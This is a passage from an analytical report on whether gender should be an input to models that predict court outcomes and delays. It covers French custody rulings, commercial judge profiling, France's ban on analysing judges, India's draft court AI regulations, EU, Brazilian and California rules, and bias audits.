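| Algorithm | F1 of Orillon's own model | F1 of the general model on Orillon's cases |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 90.0% | 81.8% |
| XGBoost (decision trees built in sequence) | 87.3% | 78.2% |
| Support vector classifier | 86.5% | 88.6% |

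Across the 13 judges and three algorithms, the judge's own model did better than the general model in 31 of 39 comparisons. This is fairly consistent evidence that the judge's identity helps prediction, but siblings may have inflated the advantage. Orillon's 311 rulings come from only 154 cases. Zambrano split the data by ruling rather than by case, and he doesn't mention keeping siblings together. A judge's own model may therefore have trained on a ruling about a sibling of a child in the test set, with nearly the same facts and often the same result. The general model didn't have this advantage on that judge's cases.

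The single-judge models may also have learned patterns shared across a court rather than those of one judge, but the evidence is mixed. Another of the 13 judges, Gargote, also sat in Lyon, yet Gargote's random forest scored 80.2% on Orillon's cases, slightly below the general model. Orillon's model, however, scored 83.1% on Gargote's cases, well above the general model's 76.9%.

Mothers received the child's main residence in 67.3% of the rulings and fathers in 22.3%; in the rest, residence was shared. Most facts in the model, such as what each parent asked for and whether each had a job or a history of abuse, have one column for the mother and another for the father. A model can therefore give a mother's request for sole residence more weight than the same request from a father, even without a separate column for gender. A developer could relabel the parents as "appellant" and "respondent",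 but the type of residence each requested might still reveal their gender, as it did in the Spanish appeals.

The 45-point gap between mothers and fathers doesn't measure bias, because French judges may rule only on what the parties ask for, and *The Judge Variable* doesn't report separate results for fathers who asked for sole residence. The parents' requests and the child's wishes mattered most to the models. Removing them lowered the general random forest's F1 score from 79% to 61%, while removing the columns on abuse, neglect and other parenting problems hardly changed it. A language model extracted all these facts from the judgments, so some, such as whether a parent was fit to care for the child, may reflect the court's conclusions.

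Zambrano did not include the judges' gender. It could have helped only the general model, which pools judges with fewer rulings.

### Judges and law firms in American civil suits

The judge's record helped much less when Lera and colleagues forecast the outcomes of American civil suits. For each new filing, their model found the 1,000 most similar earlier cases and calculated how often plaintiffs had won before the same judge. It did the same for the law firms and also measured their experience. The inputs do not include the gender of judges or lawyers.

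The records of judges and firms contributed comparatively little once the model had the facts of the case and the results of similar ones. Adding both these records and the text of the filings raised accuracy from 58% to 61%. The study doesn't report how much of that increase came from the records alone.

The American and French findings are compatible. Zambrano studied judges with hundreds of rulings on a single question that the law leaves largely to their discretion. An American judge may have decided only a few of 1,000 similar cases from 12 states, which gives a model little to predict from. Lera and colleagues also point out that a judge's influence may already show in the pleadings and the results of comparable cases. If a judge's whole record adds so little to a prediction, her gender is unlikely to add much more.

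Identity can look more useful when it is a model's only input. *The Judge Variable* cites an experiment in which Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling predicted decisions of the European Court of Human Rights with 65% accuracy from the judges' surnames alone. However, the judge elected from the country facing the complaint normally sits on the case, so the surnames also help indicate which country that is.

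### Commercial profiles of judges

Pre/Dicta, a company in New York, sells forecasts of rulings in American federal courts. LawSites' *Legal Analytics Platform Pre/Dicta Expands Its Judicial Modeling* (2025) describes how the company searches for past cases with similar parties, lawyers and judges instead of analysing legal arguments. Its data on judges include education, political affiliation, net worth and location. Users can also look at judges who share a characteristic, and the founder, Dan Rabinowitz, gave the example of asking, "what do women do in these cases?"

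Pre/Dicta assesses new judges by comparing them with others who have "analogous biographical profiles", according to a company press release (2023). In LawSites' *New Judicial Analytics Product Predicts Motion Outcomes with Claimed 86.7% Accuracy* (2022), Rabinowitz said that accuracy was only three points lower for new judges. Foley & Lardner's *Using AI to Predict How Judges Will Rule* gives the company's figures as 86% overall and 81% for new judges, a gap of five points.

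All of these figures come from the company. Pre/Dicta has called its 86% accuracy "verified" without saying who verified it, and LawSites' 2025 report mentions no independent test. The figures are also hard to interpret without knowing the share of motions to dismiss that judges grant. The studies by Zambrano and by Lera and colleagues provide independent evidence on whether a judge's record helps prediction, but they didn't test this product or its gender filter.

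A filter for women judges can produce unreliable results even if the data are accurate, because each condition added to a search leaves fewer cases. In a demonstration for LawSites, a Pre/Dicta executive combined the judge's party with the type of motion, the defendant's industry and revenue, and the size of each side's law firm. If only 40 rulings by women remained, the margin of error on their grant rate would be about 15 percentage points in either direction.

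### Documented and feared uses

Litigants might use such tools to seek or avoid women judges. Pre/Dicta can change the judge, court or law firm in a forecast while keeping the rest of the case constant. LawSites lists "venue shopping" among the intended uses but doesn't report anyone choosing a judge by gender.

The benefit would usually be small where courts assign cases at random, because a litigant can choose the court but not the judge. With the 4-point gap in the example above, moving a case from a court where 30% of judges are women to one where 50% are would change the chance of success by 0.8 points. Even with a 17-point gap, as in the raw figures for American asylum decisions, the change would be 3.4 points.

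Steering clients away from women lawyers is also feared but undocumented. The demonstration compared two law firms, Greenberg Traurig and Susman Godfrey, rather than female and male lawyers. But if a firm did steer clients by gender, its records could soon seem to justify the practice. Suppose a woman and a man of equal skill each have 50 strong cases, of which they win 80%, and 50 weak ones, of which they win 20%. Each wins half of their cases overall. If the firm moves 20 strong cases from her to him and 20 weak ones from him to her, she will win 38% of her cases and he will win 62% of his.

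The misuse closest to being documented is evaluating women judges on unadjusted statistical associations. As an earlier section described, Bhatnagar and Huchhanavar claimed that cases before women judges in India are more prone to delay, although their importance scores could not show this. Commercial tools offer similar data on individual judges. Pre/Dicta's "baseball card" profiles compare judges with their peers, and Axios' *AI tells lawyers how judges are likely to rule* (2023) mentions data on how long each judge takes to decide. If a court used such figures in appraisals without adjusting for caseload, women who hear slower types of case would look inefficient, but this is still a fear and not a documented practice.

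### The French ban

In 2019, France banned anyone from reusing the identity data of judges and court clerks with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their real or supposed professional practices. The rule began as *Amendement no 1425*, proposed by members of the governing party (Terlier, Forteza and colleagues, 2018). The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. Courts can impose additional penalties under the criminal code, and sanctions under data protection law also apply.

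The sponsors said they wanted, among other things, to stop people from using the data to show that a judge is harsher than a colleague or rules for female claimants more often than for male ones.

The ban was a compromise between publishing judges' names freely and hiding them. In *Amendement no CL721*, an earlier proposal that lapsed, Forteza and Belhamiti noted that no European country hid judges' names at the time. French courts still publish them, except where this could threaten someone's safety or privacy.

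The Constitutional Council, which can review French laws before they take effect, upheld the ban on 21 March 2019. According to McCann FitzGerald's *France Bans Analytics of Judges' Decisions*, one question was whether the ban would hinder better knowledge of court decisions. The Council accepted parliament's aim of preventing profiles that could lead to pressure on judges or to strategic choices of court, either of which could disrupt the justice system. It found that the ban didn't discriminate between litigants or deny them a fair procedure.

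The text doesn't mention the judge's gender, so its effect on comparisons between female and male judges is uncertain. A researcher who inferred French judges' gender from their names, as Ash and colleagues did for Indian judges, would be reusing identity data to compare professional practices, even if the results included no names. The wording seems to cover such a study, although the sponsors' examples all concern individual judges.

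### Replacing names with pseudonyms

To comply with the law, Zambrano kept the judges' names apart from their decisions. He put the section of each judgment naming the judges and the section giving the outcome in separate files. A language model extracted the names, and he replaced each one with a seven-letter French word. He then extracted the outcomes and used the file name to link each one to a pseudonym, so no table contained both a real name and a result.

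It is unclear whether this satisfies the ban. The amendment has no exception for research or for pseudonyms, and the study used names to sort rulings by judge before comparing and predicting each judge's decisions. It also gives the city, the years and the number of cases for each of the 13 judges, so someone with access to the same database could probably identify some of them.

A court decision can still carry traces of the judge after names are removed. Font-Pomarol et al. (2024) trained random forests on the vocabulary of court decisions and the legislation they cite, and found that these features helped predict the judge's identity, gender and seniority. A model trained on the full text of rulings could therefore pick up differences between women and men judges even without names or a gender column.

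### Protecting judges or exposing bias

Supporters of the ban worry about how people would use profiles of judges. *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, a blog post by pommedeterresautee, a participant in the debate, describes the risks identified by a government-appointed mission on open court data, including targeting of judges, strategic choice of court and personal campaigns. The mission also feared that people would lose confidence in justice if they thought results depended on the judge instead of the law.

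Profiles can also mislead, as the French custody data show. Mothers received the main residence in 75.2% of Gargote's rulings in Lyon and in 58.1% of the rulings by Kochias, a judge in Saint-Denis on the island of Réunion. Across all judges, the rate was 70.2% in Lyon and 59.1% in Saint-Denis. A ranking would make Gargote look far more favourable to mothers than Kochias, even though about 11 of the 17 percentage points between them match the difference between their courts.

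The same data show that a ban can hide differences between judges in the same court. Orillon gave mothers the main residence in 65.3% of rulings, about 10 percentage points less often than Gargote. When each case is counted once, the margin of error puts the gap between about 1 and 19 points, and the parents before the two judges may have asked for different things. The gap does not prove bias, but a parent or a court president might reasonably want it investigated, which would require knowing who the judges are.

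Critics of the ban can point to findings that depended on identifying judges. Shefet (2020), in *Profiling of judges*, writes that such profiles are meant to reveal a judge's preferences and "maybe even bias". *The Judge Variable* describes a 2025 study by Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta that compared the asylum decisions of three judges with high grant rates and three with low ones. Vulnerable applicants, including minors and LGBT people, disproportionately came before the stricter judges but did considerably better before the others. Researchers who used judges' names this way in a French study would risk prosecution.

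A ban also doesn't stop lawyers from using informal knowledge. Herbert Dixon, a retired judge, told Axios that most observers who know their judges and court well can probably predict outcomes "well over 50%" of the time. Lawyers who appear in the same court every week can still use what they know, while a newcomer can't buy an equivalent. However, legal analytics don't necessarily help newcomers. Lera and colleagues warn that frequent litigants are best placed to use forecasts, which could strengthen companies that sue large numbers of people without lawyers.

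The mission had also considered regulating the tools. Its January 2018 report, excerpted in Conseil d'Etat's *Concours interne de recrutement d'attachés d'administration de l'Etat* (2020), a civil service exam dossier, warned that algorithms can repeat biases in past rulings. It suggested requiring companies to disclose how their algorithms work, having public authorities oversee the tools flexibly, or having an independent body certify them. Such measures could expose a weak accuracy claim or a misleading gender comparison. They would do less to protect judges from pressure, because people can also use an accurate profile to intimidate a judge.

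## Rules on what courts may predict and which inputs they may use

Few rules on court predictions bar gender as an input. Most limit what a model may predict or how it may affect people, or specify how a court must check it. Draft regulations that the Supreme Court of India published in June 2026 would stop courts from predicting the outcome of disputes but let them predict delay. A model that used gender to predict delay would not clearly break any of the draft's specific bans, so its legality would depend mainly on a general rule against bias.

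### Four kinds of restriction

An input rule bars the use of a piece of information. For example, a California law prohibits reducing damages for lost earnings because of the injured person's gender. A prediction rule bars a kind of forecast regardless of the information used, such as France's ban on forecasts about named judges.

An effect rule covers the results of using AI. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Principles to guide the safe use of AI in courts and tribunals* recommends reasonable steps to ensure that AI does not create, reproduce or worsen bias in the courts of Victoria, Australia. A court may not need to exclude gender to comply with such a rule, and excluding it may not be enough.

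A process rule requires checks or records. For example, the Law Commission of Ontario has proposed requiring anyone who relies on software output as evidence to supply a bias audit if a party or the court considers it necessary.

| Rule | What it restricts | Whom it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's draft court regulations | Prediction, effect and process | Courts, tribunals and their suppliers | Draft |
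| France's ban on profiling judges | Prediction and analysis | Everyone | In force since 2019 |
| EU Artificial Intelligence Act | Mainly process | Providers and users of AI systems | In force since 2024, with duties starting in stages |
| Brazil's Resolution 615 | Prediction, effect and process | All courts except the Supreme Federal Court | In force since 2025 |
| Council of Europe charter | Effect and process | Nobody (guidance) | Adopted in 2018 |
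| California's law on pretrial tools | Process | Pretrial services agencies | In force since 2020 |
| California's law on lost earnings | Input | Anyone calculating these damages for a court case | In force since 2020 |
| Victorian principle | Effect | Nobody | Recommendation |
| Ontario proposal | Process | Nobody | Recommendation |

### The scope of India's draft

The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026) would apply to AI used in the judicial and administrative work of every Indian court, and of tribunals and commissions that decide cases. Indian courts already use AI to translate judgments, transcribe hearings and summarise files. The current phase of the eCourts project has ₹53.57 crore (about 536 million rupees) available for future technology, according to The Week's *Supreme Court extends consultation on AI rules for courts*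 (2026).

The draft does not cover forecasts made outside the courts. A law firm could still estimate a client's chances, and an insurer could still use a model to decide what to offer. They would have to disclose their use of AI only if they used it to prepare a filing. An Indian version of Pre/Dicta could therefore sell lawyers predictions that the courts could not use.

### A delay model under the specific bans

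Bhatnagar and Huchhanavar's model predicts whether a case will take more than three years. Six of its sixteen features record the gender of judges, parties and advocates.

Regulation 16 creates a presumption in favour of AI that reduces delays or improves access to justice, but bars courts from using AI for "dispute-outcome prediction". The draft doesn't define this term, but in ordinary usage the outcome is who wins or what the court orders, and a forecast of a case's duration gives neither. The two kinds of forecast could overlap if quick cases in a particular court nearly always ended in dismissal, because a forecast of a short case would then also be a forecast of its result.

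The Chief Justice may relax most of the regulations, but not the bans in regulation 20. The ban on outcome prediction is in regulation 16, so it lacks this explicit protection. However, any relaxation must respect the draft's general principles, which include regulation 16, so the Chief Justice would have difficulty approving an outcome model as an exception.

Regulation 19 comes closest to permitting the delay model. It allows courts to use AI for hearing scheduling, "docket prioritisation" and backlog monitoring, subject to prior written approval and supervision by court officers. Predicting which cases will run late is useful for all three.

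Regulation 20 bans risk scoring, including scores for reoffending, flight risk and bail eligibility. The draft defines risk scoring as scoring an individual on the probability of their future behaviour. A delay forecast scores a case rather than an individual, so it falls outside this definition. COMPAS and the American bail scores fall within it, whether or not they use gender as an input. The Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* (2026) points out that India would avoid the dispute over such tools by keeping them out of judicial decisions.

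Regulation 20 also forbids AI that predicts, profiles or infers the future conduct of parties, accused persons, witnesses or legal representatives, and this ban is a greater threat to the delay model. Delay depends partly on what these people do, for example on how often an advocate asks for an adjournment. If the model predicts a longer case because the advocate is a woman, a critic could call that an inference about how she will behave. A defender could answer that the model predicts only how long the case will last and that the court's own habits may explain the association. Four of the six gender features describe parties or advocates, and removing them would greatly weaken the critic's argument.

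The list does not include judges. A court could therefore predict how quickly a judge will work without breaking this ban, and regulation 19 permits tools for "court performance assessment". Regulation 20 bars surveillance or continuous monitoring of judges and any use of AI that may compromise judicial independence. A live dashboard of judges' predicted delays would probably break the rule on monitoring, but a yearly comparison might not. A court might therefore still be able to appraise women judges on statistics that ignore their caseload, the misuse described in the previous section.

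Regulation 20 also bars courts from using an unexplainable system where it could materially affect someone's rights or liberty. A system counts as explainable if a litigant without technical knowledge can get an account of the factors and weightings behind its output. The importance scores that Bhatnagar and Huchhanavar published would not be enough, because they don't show whether a litigant's gender raised or lowered her forecast. A simpler model could meet the standard. Whether the ban applies depends on how the court uses the forecast, since a later hearing date matters much more to someone in jail awaiting trial than to a company pursuing a small debt.

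### When a delay model perpetuates bias

These bans don't settle whether the model may use gender. Regulation 6 bars any AI system that "perpetuates, amplifies, or introduces bias" on grounds that include sex and gender. Because the rule concerns a system's effects, including a gender column doesn't automatically break it, and a system could still violate it after the column is deleted.

In the invented court from the section on removing gender, much depends on how the court uses the forecast. Women and men each have 1,000 cases, and the court treats women worse, which adds 10 percentage points to their risk of delay. Family cases run late 70% of the time for women and 60% for men. For other cases, the rates are 40% and 30%. Suppose the court has 500 early hearing slots and gives them out by predicted delay, drawing lots when forecasts are equal.

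| Who gets the 500 early slots | Gender included | Gender dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Cases most likely to run late | 500 women's, 0 men's | 357 women's, 143 men's |
| Cases most likely to finish on time | 0 women's, 500 men's | 192 women's, 308 men's |

A court that wants to speed up slow cases would use the first policy. Including gender then directs help to the people the court has been delaying. The slots go to 350 cases that would otherwise have run late, compared with about 336 if the developer drops gender. But a man with a family case gets no slot because he is a man, and he could argue that the system introduces bias against him.

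A court that wants to clear as many cases as possible might use the second policy. The same model would then exclude women from the early slots because the court has been slow with their cases, which strongly amplifies the existing bias. Dropping gender as an input helps, but women would still get only 38% of the slots, although they bring half of the cases.

An official applying regulation 6 would therefore have to examine the scheduling policy as well as the model. The draft doesn't explain what counts as bias or which comparison between women and men to use. In this example, testing for equal shares of slots and testing for equal treatment of similar cases would lead to different decisions.

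Regulation 14 also bars courts from using systems trained on "demonstrably biased datasets", another phrase the draft leaves undefined. A court could not meet this rule by deleting the gender column, because the past delays in its records would still be unequal. The word "demonstrably" could also discourage research, because a court that measured its unequal treatment of women would produce the evidence for banning models trained on its records. A court that never checked could claim that nobody had demonstrated any bias.

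For the Indian records, nobody has yet shown that women are treated unequally with respect to delay. Objections to the gender labels, which a classifier inferred from names, may be easier to support.

### Impact assessments and in-house audits

Regulation 35 would require the responsible authority to obtain a technical and ethical impact assessment before approving a system. The assessment would have to cover the quality and representativeness of the training data and the risks of bias and error. The authority would have six months after the regulations take effect to set a standard format for it, which could set out the comparisons that regulation 6 leaves unspecified. Regulation 36 would also allow a trial in an isolated environment, with fairness as one of the criteria, before the forecasts affect any real case.

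A competent assessor should notice the leakage in Bhatnagar and Huchhanavar's model and ask for a comparison of women's and men's cases of the same type in the same court, which their paper lacks.

Regulation 38 requires audits at least once a year. Courts must conduct them "in-house", and may not share code, algorithms or datasets with outsiders for audits off the court's premises. This might allow an outside expert to work inside the building, but it suggests that courts would mostly audit themselves. Courts would record the results in a register and publish a summary each year. The draft doesn't require them to publish separate error rates for women and men.

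Court files need protection because they contain names, addresses and details of people's private lives. But independent reviewers can find problems that developers miss. The Takshashila Institution's *Takshashila Policy Advisory* proposes independent audits under confidentiality constraints, and auditable standards for detecting bias under regulation 6. Such audits would protect the files while letting someone other than the court check its system.

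Chambers and Partners describes the courts' earlier use of AI as "scattered experiments", so yearly audits would also be a big step for them. Some of the older tools may lack the records needed for an audit.

A litigant who suspected gender bias in a delay model would have a weaker remedy than one harmed by a banned risk score. Regulation 52 gives people a specific right to apply to the court only for harm from uses that regulation 20 prohibits, and a breach of regulation 6 alone is not one of them. Courts would still have to tell parties when AI materially assists in managing their case, and the litigant could complain to the new national AI body or rely on other law.

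### After the consultation closed

The Supreme Court of India's *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026) moved the deadline for comments from 20 June to 15 July 2026. On the last day, the digital rights group SFLC.in filed its *Comments on the draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), welcoming the initiative but criticising the safeguards for sensitive judicial data as inadequate.

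According to LiveLaw, an association of Supreme Court advocates raised the more basic objection that the Constitution lets the Supreme Court make rules for its own procedure but not impose binding regulations on the High Courts, which have their own rule-making powers. The draft partly avoids this problem because the regulations would take effect in each High Court, and in the lower courts under it, only when that High Court's Chief Justice set a date. But the lower courts, where delay models would be most useful, could then end up with different rules in different states.

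A 24 November 2026 article on AI in Indian courts in Jagran, a Hindi newspaper, described the regulations as still a draft, and there was no public sign of a final version by early December. Some courts already have their own rules, including the Kerala High Court, which introduced an AI policy in 2025.

The Supreme Court has been more cautious about ordering bias audits elsewhere in government. In August 2026 it heard a petition seeking, among other things, independent bias audits of AI in policing and welfare. The Pioneer's *SC asks authorities to consider suggestions on framing guidelines on AI ethics* (2026) reports that the judges called the matter highly technical and a question of policy. They asked the authorities to consider the petitioner's suggestions and closed the case without ruling on the merits.

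### The European Union's high-risk category

As the Supreme Court Observer notes, the European Union regulates many of the judicial uses of AI that India would ban. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) classes a system as high-risk if a judicial authority uses it to help research or interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a particular case. A model used to predict case outcomes for a judge would usually fall into this category. Its provider would have to manage risks, document the system, allow for human oversight and examine the training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination.

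A delay model might be exempt from these duties. The Act's introductory text excludes purely ancillary administrative work that doesn't affect the administration of justice in individual cases. A forecast of next year's backlog fits that description well, but a model that sets the order of hearings fits it less well because the order affects individual litigants. A law firm's private forecast would also fall outside the court category, since the firm is not acting for a judicial authority.

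Since February 2025, the Act has banned the use of AI in the EU to assess someone's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime, so it is narrower than India's proposed ban on risk scoring.

Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, the duties for high-risk court systems apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for this category. A provider therefore has to check the current timetable before assuming that the bias checks already apply.

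The Act lets providers of high-risk systems check for bias using special categories of personal data, which EU law otherwise protects strictly. They may do so only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They must also limit access to the data, keep other parties from receiving it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the storage period has ended.

The permission doesn't normally cover gender, because the EU's data protection regulation doesn't list sex or gender among its special categories, which include racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. An auditor therefore doesn't need the permission to record whether a plaintiff is a woman. The ordinary rules still apply, including the requirement for a legal basis and the principle of data minimisation, which limits personal data to what the purpose requires.

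Data minimisation can be an obstacle to recording gender. In January 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a French railway company that made customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when they bought tickets. The court held that the company did not need this information to address customers personally, since it could use a neutral greeting. A court office that asked for litigants' gender only to write polite letters would face the same objection. It would have a much better argument if it needed the information to check a high-risk system for bias. The AI Act doesn't require that check for a delay model outside the high-risk category, so the office would need another justification for collecting gender, such as equality law.

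Gender can also reveal protected information when combined with other facts. In a divorce file, the spouses' genders may indicate their sexual orientation. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that data about a person's partner can fall into a special category because it can reveal that person's sexual orientation. An audit of family cases may therefore need stronger safeguards than an audit of contract claims, even if both use the same gender column.

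### Brazil and the Council of Europe

Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts, adopted Resolution 615 in March 2025. Like India's draft, it bars some predictions about people. Courts may not use AI to predict crime or reoffending from personal traits or behaviour as grounds for a judicial decision. They also may not use AI that ranks people by behaviour or social situation to judge how plausible their claims or testimony are.

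But the resolution has no general ban on predicting outcomes. AI that reaches conclusions about how the law applies to specific facts counts as high-risk and requires an impact assessment and monitoring. Management reports and statistical analyses of court decisions count as low-risk, provided they don't replace human evaluation. A model that predicts delays to help plan staffing would probably also be low-risk.

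Brazil's rules are more explicit than India's about what a court must do when it finds bias. The court must correct the system and, if it can't remove the discriminatory bias, stop using it. This rule could be hard to apply when a model accurately forecasts an unequal court. In the invented example, the model that uses gender matches the true rates of delay, and the only way to remove the gap between women and men without losing accuracy is to change how the court treats women.

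The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has an ethical charter on AI in judicial systems, which its commission on the efficiency of justice adopted in December 2018. The charter calls for care to ensure that AI doesn't reproduce or worsen discrimination, and encourages using machine learning to combat it. The charter isn't binding, although a court can adopt its principles in a contract or policy.

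An appendix sorts uses by how much caution they need. It lists profiling judges and predicting court decisions among the uses that require further scientific study, and reserves its strongest warnings for uses such as profiling individuals in criminal cases. A few months later, France made profiling judges a crime.

### Two working rules in California

California's Senate Bill 36 (2019) requires agencies that use risk assessments to advise judges on release before trial to validate those tools at least every three years. Validation means measuring how accurately a tool predicts missed hearings and new crimes, and checking for disparate effects or bias by gender, race or ethnicity. Agencies must also publish the tool's items and their weights, so a defendant can find out whether gender is among them. In *State v. Loomis*, by contrast, neither side could establish how the tool used gender.

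The law doesn't require a tool to include or exclude gender. An agency could use the Public Safety Assessment, which leaves gender out, but would still need to know defendants' gender for the validation. If it then found that women reoffended less often than men with the same score, as the study of the federal PCRA did, officials would know that the score overstated women's risk, but the law would leave them to decide what to do about it.

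California's Senate Bill 41 (2019) bars reducing damages for lost earnings or earning capacity on the basis of race, ethnicity or gender in personal injury and wrongful death cases. When someone is seriously injured, an expert may estimate what that person would have earned without the injury. If the expert uses tables of average earnings by gender, the estimates are lower for women because women earn less than men on average.

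Suppose an injury leaves a ten-year-old girl unable to ever work. If men earn an average of $60,000 a year and women $50,000, a 40-year career would be worth $2.4 million for a boy and $2 million for a girl, leaving aside inflation and interest. The law prevents an expert from reducing the girl's damages by $400,000 because of her gender.

The gender-specific earnings figure may well be the more accurate forecast if pay gaps persist. California excludes it anyway, because using it would make an injured girl bear the cost of unequal pay before she had looked for a job. It would also make injuring a girl cheaper than injuring a boy. These reasons for excluding gender apply even if it predicts earnings well.

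The rule bars only reductions, so it doesn't clearly require the same figure for everyone. One expert could use a blended average of $55,000 for the girl without reducing her damages because of her gender, and another could use the male average for an injured boy. The law also doesn't mention proxies for gender. For an adult, years of part-time work can lower the estimate, and women are more likely to have worked part-time to care for children. An expert can present those years as the person's own work history, even though they correlate with gender.

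A company that predicts damages awards would have to account for the change. A model trained on awards from before 2020 could have learned the old reductions for women, either from a gender column or from occupation and hours of work. If courts now follow the new law, the model's forecasts for women would be too low. An insurer that relied on them could weaken the law by offering women less in settlements that no judge reviews.

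### Keeping gender for tests but not for predictions

A rule that excludes gender from a model can make it harder to find out how the model treats women. The simplest way for a court to comply is to stop recording gender, but then an auditor can't compare the model's errors for women and men. Data minimisation also encourages courts to stop recording gender, since a scheduling tool can work without it.

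India's draft limits a system to personal data that are "strictly necessary" for the court's purpose in deploying it, and applies this limit to audits as well as to design and deployment. If the purpose is scheduling hearings, a literal reader could conclude that even an auditor may not collect data on gender. The better reading is that checking for bias is itself one of the system's required purposes, because regulation 9 requires mechanisms to detect bias and regulation 35 requires an assessment of its risks. But the draft doesn't make this explicit, and a cautious official might choose not to collect the data.

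Regulation 20 requires approval before anyone uses personal data to train or test a system. Regulation 48 requires courts to anonymise the data first, as far as they can without making it useless for the purpose. The eCourts records contain names but not gender, and the names are the only available clue to it. The court would therefore have to add a gender label, by asking litigants or inferring it, before removing the names.

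The usual solution is to keep gender in a separate file. When a case begins, the court gives it a random code and stores the code with the litigant's gender where the developers can't see it. The developers train the model on a table without the gender column. After the cases end, an auditor uses the codes to match each litigant's gender with the model's forecast and the actual result, calculates the error rates for women and men, and publishes only the totals.

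A court doesn't need every litigant's gender to audit a model for gender bias. By the estimate in the section on audits, about 3,300 women's cases and a similar number of men's would usually be enough to detect a five-point gap in true positive rates, a very small sample in a country with tens of millions of pending cases. The court could ask randomly selected litigants their gender, explain that the answer won't affect their case, and delete the individual answers after the audit. It would need a larger sample to examine particular states or types of case. People who decline to answer could differ from those who agree, so the auditor should report how many declined.

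California in effect requires this separation for any pretrial tool that leaves gender out, because the agency must still test the tool for gender bias. The EU's safeguards for special categories of data describe a similar arrangement for race or religion, and a court could voluntarily apply them to gender. Prince and Schwarcz's proposed duty to collect and disclose data on protected groups would help in places that lack such rules. Takshashila's proposal for confidential independent audits covers who should have access to the file.

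Separation lets an auditor find an error but doesn't correct it. In the invented court, the audit would show that the model without gender underpredicts women's risk of delay by 4.5 percentage points. The developer could respond by averaging gender out, but women's forecasts would still be too low. Putting gender back as an input would make them accurate. An effect rule such as India's regulation 6 could allow either response, depending on what the court did with the forecasts. A rule that barred gender from the training data would prevent both.
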